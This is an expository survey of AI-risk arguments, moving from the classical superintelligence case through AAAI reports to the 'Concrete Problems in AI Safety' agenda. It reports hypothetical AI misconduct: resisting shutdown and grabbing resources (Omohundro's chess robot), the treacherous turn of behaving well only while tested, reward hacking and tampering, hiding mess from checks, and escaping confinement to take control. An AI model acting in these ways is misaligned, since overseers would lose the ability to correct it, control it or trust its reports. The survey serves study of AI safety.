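# AI risk arguments from mainstream machine learning scientists

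## The scientists and the superintelligence argument they inherited

Almost since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began, a few people have worried that it might produce machines more capable than their makers, which would escape human control. For decades, the fullest statements of this worry came from a handful of writers, most of them outside the big AI laboratories. In the 2010s and 2020s, some of the field's best-known scientists began publishing their own arguments. Several of these reach the same conclusions as the older ones, including the possibility of human extinction, but by different reasoning.

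### The scientists

Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The label "mainstream machine learning scientist" fits a researcher whose standing comes from technical work in AI, as shown by prizes, textbooks, or offices in professional bodies. It does not indicate how many colleagues share the researcher's views on risk.

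Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks behind today's image recognisers and chatbots. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research have both served as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading AI society. In 2016, Dario Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in learning systems. They held no comparable offices but count as mainstream scientists because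 of their technical work at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and now runs it.

Four other writers built the older case. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, was chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Stephen Omohundro is an American computer scientist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky and Bostrom found their most committed readers among the rationalists, who gathered online around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and the effective altruists, an overlapping community that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

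Good and Omohundro also had technical careers, so the two groups don't divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. Still, Dietterich and Horvitz observed in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015) that the prominent people then warning about risks to humanity's survival came mostly from outside computer science.

### The vocabulary

Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that the central technical concept in AI is the agent, an entity that perceives and acts. Even a thermostat fits this definition, since it registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off.

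An objective is the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximise or minimise, such as minutes of travel for a route planner. Researchers needed a definition of intelligence on which to found the field of AI, and Russell reports that the one that prevailed measures a machine's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to serve its objectives. This definition does not require the objectives to be good.

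Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with training. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, run them through a program, and use an algorithm to adjust the program's internal numbers after each mistake until mistakes become rare.

In reinforcement learning the system learns from the results of its own actions. A program learning the board game Go might play a very large number of games, receive +1 for each win and −1 for each loss, and shift towards the moves that tended to precede wins. Those numbers are rewards. In the usual formulation the program learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that maximises the expected value of

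r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later counts as 0.729. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

A large language model is a large neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a text. Given "she put the kettle on to make a cup of", it assigns a high probability to "tea". Developers then usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and follow instructions. Connecting it to tools such as a web browser lets it act as well as write, which makes it an agent in the fuller sense.

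Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what people actually want from it. Dietterich and Horvitz give the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A car that then drives at 125 miles an hour among pedestrians has obeyed the instruction but is badly misaligned.

### The argument in seven premises

The worry about superintelligent machines began within computing. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Russell's argument draws on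 both men.

Good, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom supplied the steps between such warnings and a conclusion. One can set out their combined case, the classical superintelligence argument, as seven premises:

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence.
2. Such machines may improve themselves rapidly.
3. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (goal independence).
4. Most final goals give a system reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as preserving itself and gaining resources.
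5. The right goal is hard to specify and hard to instil.
6. A sufficiently superior system could take control and keep it.
7. The stakes include human extinction and the loss of humanity's long-term future.

The conclusion is that catastrophe is a plausible outcome of building such a machine unless somebody first solves the problem of its goals. None of the four wrote the argument in exactly this form. The closest short version is *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), a seven-page essay that touches on nearly all of the premises.

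**Premise 1** goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that such a machine is possible because the human level of intelligence is an accident of evolution, far below what physics allows, and computers already far outperform people at arithmetic and chess. They add that the argument depends on how efficiently the machine can steer the future towards its goals, not on whether it is conscious. The premise includes no date for the machine's arrival. Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence* (2014) that forecasters since the 1940s have often placed human-level machines about twenty years ahead, with the expected date moving a year later every year. He attributes this to technical difficulties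 greater than the pioneers foresaw, and denies that the failed forecasts show such machines to be impossible.

**Premise 2** also comes from Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can design a better machine than they could. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would then follow "unquestionably". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 piece by Good. Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He mentioned the danger only in a proviso, saying that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

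Good's reasoning shows why one better machine might lead to another, but it does not settle how long each round of improvement would take. If every redesign takes half as long as the one before, a first round of one year leads to an unlimited number of rounds within two years. If every redesign takes twice as long, the process keeps slowing down. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky noted that many people had since questioned Good's passage, and he treated the growth rate as an open problem. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe a second way to a sudden transition, which they call computing overhang. Hardware might keep getting cheaper for years while the software for general intelligence stays out of reach. When someone writes that software, there would already be enough hardware to run many copies of it, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

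The best-known statement of **Premise 3** is what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that, in principle, a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to reach goals. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Yudkowsky had made the related point in 2008 that people read human motives into alien minds. His example was the pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find human women attractive.

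The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognize what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp moral facts or be motivated by them. He concedes some exceptions. A very dim system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. A larger limit is that the thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely the first very capable machine is to have a bad goal, so the argument also needs premise 5.

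**Premise 4** comes from Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He used "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless their builders explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so allowing that would score very low by its own objective, and it will act to prevent it. More space, time, matter and energy would help it play more and better chess, so it will try to acquire them, with no built-in concern for whom that hurts. Omohundro also thought people could not simply forbid such a system to improve itself, because it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that some very clever adults vehemently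 disputed the argument, though its logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends.

Bostrom generalised the point under the name instrumental convergence. He lists five subgoals that serve a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. A modest final goal may not remove the incentive to pursue them. A system that must make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, so long as checking has no downside for it and no alternative is better. But his thesis is more qualified than its popular versions. A system with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and one that faces rivals of similar strength may not benefit from expanding.

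**Premise 5** involves two difficulties, specifying a goal and instilling it in the system. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, contains the standard illustration of the first. The builders give a system the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While the system is weak, it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and the sponsor is delighted. Once it is capable enough, it pursues the same goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

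Instilling goals is a separate problem, because builders who knew exactly what to ask for would still need a way to make the system pursue it. Bostrom points out that although goal independence allows for a superintelligence with humane goals, it does not make one easy to build, and a system that cares only about the decimals of pi is probably easier. Builders would also have to decide whose values to use. Muehlhauser and Bostrom ask the reader to imagine that the ancient Greeks had made their own values, including slavery, the permanent goals of the machines that succeeded them.

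**Premise 6** is the step from a dangerous goal to a lasting defeat. Bostrom treats it most fully in his 2014 book, where he argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate everyone else. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, makes the strong claim that such a system has the means to control any resources on earth, including human beings. Muehlhauser and Bostrom write that people would then be in no better position to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with people. They doubt that confinement would help for long, because people trying to keep the machine off the internet would have to outwit something cleverer than they are. Even if a cautious team succeeded, less cautious competitors would probably be close behind.

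Bostrom argues that testing could fail to reveal the danger because of what he calls the treacherous turn. In the excerpt he imagines years in which driverless trucks and military drones have accidents, engineers make them smarter, and the accidents decline. People reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer. A research group then tests a far more general system in a sealed environment, where it behaves perfectly, and releases it. A system with good goals would behave well under test, but so would one with bad goals that could predict the consequences of showing them. This reply defends the premise but leaves it unclear what observation of a weaker system could count strongly against the danger.

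**Premise 7** concerns what would be lost. The line that writers on the subject have repeated most comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, which says that the machine neither loves nor hates people, but they are made of atoms it can use for something else. On this view, extinction is a side effect of gathering resources, made more likely because the machine correctly infers that people would object. Bostrom's term "existential risk" is wider than extinction. It also covers any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a good future, such as a world in which some people survive under the lasting rule of a machine with worthless goals. He holds that stakes this large call for serious study of an intelligence explosion even if its probability were only moderately small. Muehlhauser and Bostrom also discuss the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that people might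 regard the machines that replace them as their children. They answer that even someone willing to make that sacrifice would have to work hard to ensure that the successors were worth it, and not just vast masses of hardware evaluating the Riemann hypothesis.

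## What AI's professional bodies said about risk, 2009–2015

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. Part of their task was to respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines. In its description of the project, AAAI traced those fears to Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, to films, and to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who expected ever more powerful machines to lead to a "singularity".

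### The 2009 panel

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Its 25 members included Dietterich, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky did not take part.

After several months of discussion by email and phone, nineteen of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new way of modifying genetic material. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their interim report that August, accepted the comparison only in part, because the biologists had faced urgent developments and had recently halted their experiments, while AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own scientists openly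 called somewhat disappointing.

One of the panel's three subgroups, led by David McAllester, covered pace, concerns and control, and reviewed earlier writing about runaway machines. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and shifting attention to nearer problems that people could act on. Its members also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the full range of a complex computer system's possible behavior, to avoid surprises.

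Those recommendations are compatible, since an engineer can think a bridge very unlikely to fall and still want better ways of calculating its load. The reassurance is the weaker part because Horvitz and Selman wanted scientists to share the reasons for their comfort but did not set them out, and reported no vote or probability. The closest they came to an argument was the remark about slow progress, which could reassure people only while progress stayed slow.

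The subgroup on shorter-term challenges discussed privacy, the handover of control between machines and people, and malicious software that might study a person for a long time before attacking. The panel knew of no such attack but favoured research on defences before there was evidence of one. The subgroup on ethics and law asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly that nobody had foreseen. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people without having any feelings.

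### What changed in five years

Horvitz wanted the discussion to continue, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a century-long study of AI's effects, with a new panel reporting every five years. Its founding document, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), listed loss of control as one of 18 topics. Horvitz asked whether this was possible and what paths might lead to it. He wrote that anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted", and that research could provide one by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. He also worried that premature fear might slow or stop useful research.

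Selman thought that opinion in the field had moved further than this. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, he recalled that the general feeling in 2009 had favoured careful study without much urgency. The warnings came from outside AI, and the panel found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He reported that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

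His main explanation was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and search that needed a description of the program's surroundings, which usually nothing could supply. Even Stanley, the self-driving car Thrun worked on in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once programs could interpret camera and microphone input, researchers could apply the older methods to the real world.

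Much of the improvement came from deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it needed roughly thousands of times more computing power and data to succeed. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

This is one man's impression, with no survey behind it. On his account, researchers had revised their view of how soon very capable machines might arrive. None of his reasons concerned the goals of machines or whether people could switch them off, and premises 3 to 6 of the classical argument had little to do with the change. Researchers also had less reason to trust the reassuring view of 2009, since the same field had failed to foresee its own biggest advance.

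Selman found no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain dangerous experiments physically and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the underlying technologies, which self-driving cars also need. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one as it runs.

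### The open letter and its research priorities

By the end of 2014 the subject had reached the general public. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk compared developing it to summoning a demon. In January 2015 a large group of scientists and entrepreneurs published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell signed first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman. Eight members of the 2009 panel were among the earliest signatories, as were Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

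Such a mixed group could sign because the letter required little agreement. It does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The signatories asked for more research on the grounds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and a person who thought a catastrophe almost impossible could support that. Journalists nevertheless reported the letter as an alarm. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University who thought a machine takeover would probably never happen, complained of a new round of "harrowing headlines".

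A longer paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. It discussed each first for the systems of the day and then for future systems that might match the breadth of human abilities.

Verification means proving that a system meets a formal specification, or in the paper's informal version, "Did I build the system right?" The proof shows that

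if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

A system with such a proof can still do harm if the assumption φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, φ would be false if the designers of a self-driving car had assumed that every road has lane markings. To illustrate a wrong requirement, the paper describes a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This meets the requirement without giving the owners the clean floor they wanted.

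Choosing the right ψ is the problem of validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Nobody can prove that ψ is the right choice, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Security deals with deliberate manipulation by unauthorised people, and control deals with whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

In discussing more general future systems, Russell and colleagues drew directly on the classical argument. Under validity, they discussed how hard it would be to write down human preferences in full, giving the example of turning an entire body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Under control, they cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the claim that a system with a task has reason to avoid being switched off. They introduced the claims with phrases such as "It has been argued", so Premises 4 and 5 had entered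 a mainstream research agenda, though as questions to investigate.

The 2015 paper "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also explained why anyone should work on the safety of machines that might never exist. It said that researchers' estimates of the chance of building such machines varied widely, but that few would say with great confidence that the chance was negligible, given the record of such predictions. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The paper argued that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment in safety, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

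The Rutherford story shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but experts have also dismissed many things that never happened. The insurance analogy is stronger. It supports spending something on precautions but gives no basis for deciding how much, because insurers have records of how often houses burn down and nobody has such records for superintelligent machines.

### Dietterich and Horvitz's five risks

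That same month, Dietterich, who had become president of AAAI, and Horvitz published their own statement, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), on a computing blog during the association's winter meeting. A later summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2017) lists three risks from the statement. In October, their article *Rise of Concerns about AI* in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, listed five.

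Dietterich and Horvitz began with software bugs. Engineers test the software in autopilots and spacecraft very carefully, and the two wanted similar care for AI, though they admitted that it is harder to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data. They suggested adding a process that checks whether the system is still doing what its designers intended, and steps in or raises an alarm if it isn't.

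The next risk was cyberattacks. AI programs have the usual weaknesses of software, and an attacker could also change a system's behaviour by tampering with its training data or with the preferences its designers gave it.

The third risk is named after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the boy in the tale who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. The example is a car that is told to get to the airport "as quickly as possible" and takes the instruction literally. The paper argues that a system that works with people has to reason about what they intend, judge whether most people would find a requested action reasonable, and know when to stop and ask.

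They added that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme. But the theme covers only part of the classical case. In Bostrom's story of the sponsor, the machine may understand what its builders meant, so better understanding of instructions would not solve the problem unless the system also had a reason to act on what it understood.

Another risk arises when control passes quickly between a machine and a person. Airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without a clear picture of what the aircraft was doing. The last of the five risks is economic, and Dietterich and Horvitz saw evidence that automation was partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages.

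Before this list, they described a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. They considered an autonomous system that runs without careful oversight or a failsafe and has access to equipment that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules, to a large part of the financial markets, or to major weapons. Such a system, they wrote, "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". The argument needs none of premises 1 to 4, because an ordinary fault is enough if the machine has powerful equipment and nobody is in a position to stop it. The possible harm depends on what people connect the system to, so withholding access is, at least in principle, a simpler remedy than solving the problem of a machine's goals.

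### Two readings of one article

Some readers took the January statement as a dismissal of the danger from superintelligence, while others objected that both men had just signed the open letter and were asking for more safety research. News coverage encouraged the dismissive reading. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported an interview in which Horvitz said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." In a press release from his university, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), Dietterich called machines that try to exterminate people more science fiction than scientific fact.

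The October article gives the dismissive readers some support. Dietterich and Horvitz reported "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence, doubted that runaway self-improvement was possible, and called work on near-term risks the more important task. They wrote that computer scientists should keep investigating the loss of control "even if we judge the risks to be very small". In context, this wording more likely means that they did judge the risks to be very small than that they were merely allowing for that view.

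But the same sentence says computer scientists "must continue" the work, and it covers loss of control "via any pathway", not only through an intelligence explosion. Towards the end, the article calls for deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control". If that study found a significant risk, the field would have to develop and adopt safety practices. The fairest reading is that the article treats the danger as improbable but the question as open and the research as necessary, and does not accept the classical argument.

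Their public remarks also fit that reading. Horvitz explained his confidence by saying that researchers would be "very proactive" about how they put AI to use, so his forecast assumed that people would take precautions. Dietterich welcomed the "long-overdue attention" to AI's risks and Musk's $10 million gift for safety research.

Two replies to the wider debate appeared together in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2017. In *AI Dangers*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) thought that the press had grossly distorted the open letter, and they attacked the superintelligence argument. They claimed that most of it rests on "mere logical possibility". Faster chips do not guarantee better algorithms, and recent successes had come on narrow tasks with large amounts of labelled data. Scientists understand climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the threat and plan a response. Dubhashi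 and Lappin thought that AI was nowhere near that point and that the real danger was to jobs.

The objection about logical possibility weakens premise 3 (goal independence) somewhat, but it has less effect on premise 4, which concerns what most goals would lead a machine to do. Dubhashi and Lappin also held that nobody could yet credibly assess the risk, which, if true, weakens their own judgment that its probability was "exceedingly small". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had started from much the same ignorance and concluded that some research was worth funding.

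Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh answered Dietterich and Horvitz more directly in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He wrote that they had downplayed the fears of Hawking and others while listing real threats from AI. He argued that this was only an apparent paradox, because every threat on their list came from machines that are too dumb, not too smart. People see a program beat the world's best Go players and assume that it must be clever in other ways, so they trust such systems outside their narrow expertise. A medical program, for example, may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never built to diagnose.

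That explanation works well for bugs and for the car that takes its passenger literally. It works badly for job losses, since a machine has to be good at the work to replace the worker. Bundy's evidence is also dated. He relied on the narrowness of systems like IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but a single large language model can now write programs, translate and answer medical questions. He thought general intelligence was possible but too distant to worry about.

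Bundy believed that dumb machines threaten individuals and not humanity, except for a machine with the power to launch weapons of mass destruction. In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system that would detect Soviet missiles and destroy them from space. It would have had to act within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that it would probably respond to a false alarm and start the war it was supposed to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, and each time a person was there to call off the response.

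## Accidents and robustness as engineering problems, 2016–2017

Dietterich and Horvitz had asked for systems that understand what people mean and that people can stop, but they only outlined the research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave a far more technical list of problems that they thought researchers could already study in experiments on the machine learning systems of the time.

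### Where accidents come from

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it caused unexpected harm. The definition applies however intelligent the system is, but excludes attacks by hackers and deliberate misuse, which the paper lists as separate fields of research.

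"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, and then even a system that learns perfectly from unlimited data will do harm. In other cases the designer can recognise a good result but can check only a few, so the system has to extrapolate to the rest. In a third group the objective is right but the learning goes wrong, because the training data were scarce or badly chosen or the model was too simple for the situation. More data may fix a failure of learning, but it will only make a system with the wrong objective better at pursuing that objective.

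### One robot, five problems

Amodei and colleagues illustrate all this with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Two of their five problems come from a wrong objective.

One problem is negative side effects. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers rewarded it for cleaning and forgot about vases, and an objective gives no value to anything it omits. They could add a penalty for broken vases, but an office also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage.

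The other is reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up has an incentive to make more messes, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt. Amodei and colleagues thought such failures had general causes, not just careless design. A robot can judge an office only through its sensors, so designers often end up rewarding what it sees. Complicated systems also have more bugs for a learning program to exploit. A third cause is Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Cleaning normally uses bleach in proportion to the work done, but if designers reward the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain. A capable enough system might even interfere with the sensor or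 circuit that delivers its reward. Some researchers regard this, called reward tampering, as a route to loss of control.

The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when checking a system's work takes too long to do every time. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object. The staff want an office they would still be happy with after inspecting it for hours, but nobody has hours to spare for each round of training, so designers use quick checks such as "is there any visible dirt?" Amodei and colleagues proposed giving a system its true reward in, say, a random 10% of training episodes and testing whether it could learn almost as fast as with the reward in every episode, by working out which quick checks predict it. They argued that such a robot would avoid hiding dirt under the rug, because that breaks the link between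 the quick checks and the true reward, though this works only if the occasional careful inspection includes looking under the rug.

Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding disasters while a system learns by trying things. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never push a wet mop into a socket. Engineers can sometimes prevent a disaster with a programmed rule, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That requires knowing in advance what can go wrong, which is much harder for a system running a power grid.

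The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The robot may use harsh factory cleaning products on an office floor, or wash a pet with soap because it has never come across a pet. Misplaced confidence makes this worse. The researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clear recordings make mistakes on noisy ones with high confidence. A safety check that relies on a learned model can fail in the same way without anyone noticing.

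### Penalising side effects

A general way to avoid side effects would spare designers from listing every vase. The obvious candidate is a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(sᵢ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the room's initial state, sᵢ is its current state, d measures the distance between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot has to move a box across the room. Moving it earns 5 points, and driving through the vase saves enough time to earn another 0.1. With no penalty, the robot gets 5.1 for breaking the vase and 5.0 for going around it, so it breaks the vase. If it also loses one point for each object that has changed since the start, it loses two points for breaking the vase, because the box has moved too, and one for going around. The scores are then 3.1 and 4.0, so it goes around.

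Then a colleague puts a cup of coffee on the desk. The cup wasn't there at the start, so the robot loses a point, which it can regain by taking the cup away. More generally, Amodei and colleagues write that such a system resists every source of change, including other people's actions and the natural course of events.

They improve on this by comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. The cup would have been on the desk anyway, so leaving it there carries no penalty, and removing it now counts as a change. The vase would have been whole, so the robot still loses a point for breaking it. But standing still is not always passive, for example if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. The designers could instead start from a policy they know to be safe, though not very good, and let the robot improve on it cautiously.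 They would still have to choose what d measures. A running fan changes the room constantly if the description of the room records the position of each blade, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

Another approach is to penalise influence, so that the robot doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to spill it. One measure of influence from information theory is empowerment, which is roughly the number of different outcomes an agent could reliably bring about, expressed in bits. An agent that can choose among n distinguishable outcomes has log₂ n bits. Giving a key to an agent locked in a small room increases its empowerment.

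Empowerment is a flawed measure because it counts an agent's options and ignores the size of their effects. An agent that can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has two options, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or one bit. If an agent makes ten moves, choosing each from eight possibilities, while somebody writes them all down, there are 8¹⁰ possible records. That agent has 30 bits of empowerment, even though its only effect is a written list of moves. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to smash a vase today to remove its own option of smashing it tomorrow.

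All these penalties assume that changes to the world are bad on average, because the world as it stands partly reflects what people want. That is plausible in a tidy office but much less so when the office is on fire, since a penalty with a passive baseline would count putting out the fire as a side effect. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that people care about harm to others and don't mind side effects that everyone likes. Telling harmful side effects from welcome ones would require a model of what people want, which they thought practical systems were a long way from having.

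### Why they set superintelligence aside

Public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives, and Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book as their example. They thought accidents could be discussed without such extreme scenarios, and that dwelling on those scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They did not claim that superintelligence was impossible or its dangers small, and they expected work on present systems to remain useful as systems grew more powerful.

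"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave three reasons to expect accidents to get worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a system interacts closely with its surroundings, was becoming more promising. Systems and their environments were growing more complex, which created more things to damage and more ways for a system to exploit flaws in its reward. Systems were also becoming more autonomous. A speech recogniser gives its output to a person, but a program controlling an industrial process may do harm that nobody can correct in time.

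This argument needs only a version of the fifth of the seven classical premises, that goals are hard to specify and instil. Its conclusion is also modest. The paper calls small accidents "a very concrete threat" and the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge". It also concedes that designers usually catch such problems in simple systems. An advertising program with a faulty objective, for example, loses some revenue until somebody replaces it. Whether such problems lead to disaster therefore depends mostly on the trend towards autonomy. If people can still notice and correct mistakes, the five problems remain ordinary engineering problems.

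### Dietterich on what a system doesn't know

Dietterich's 2016 presidential address to AAAI was published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). In the published version, he argued that AI was not yet robust enough for the uses that its recent successes were encouraging. Errors by an advertising program or a phone assistant do little harm, but errors in surgery, power grids and self-driving cars can kill. He was most worried about autonomous weapons, because every robot in a force might share the same flaw, and he favoured a treaty banning them.

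He distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertainties that a system's model of the world represents, such as which of several listed diseases a patient has. Unknown unknowns are missing from the model, such as a disease that isn't on the list. Engineers can't build a complete model. They could list fuel and battery power among the conditions for a car to start and still forget that there must be no potato in the exhaust pipe. A more complex model also needs more training data, or its error rate rises.

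To handle known unknowns, Dietterich mainly proposed planning against an imaginary opponent who can make the model wrong by only a limited amount. An opponent without a limit would lead to plans too cautious to be useful.

Risk-sensitive choice is one example. Suppose two policies for managing a fishery receive scores from 0, when the stock collapses, to 10:

| Policy | Nine times in ten | One time in ten | Average | Average of worst tenth |
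|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 5 |

Most systems maximise the average outcome and so pick the bold policy, whereas a system that maximises the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk, picks the cautious one. In Dietterich's example, this method raised the average of the worst tenth from 3.06 to 3.94 but lost a significant share of the best results.

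Caution also protects against mistakes in the model. Dietterich reports a proof by Shie Mannor and colleagues that maximising the average of the worst tenth of outcomes is equivalent to maximising the ordinary average against an opponent who can multiply probabilities by up to ten. In the fishery, the opponent could turn the one-in-ten bad outcome into a certainty. The bold policy would then score 0 and the cautious one 5, as in the last column. This kind of caution offers no protection against a new fish disease if the model gives it zero probability, because multiplying by ten leaves it at zero.

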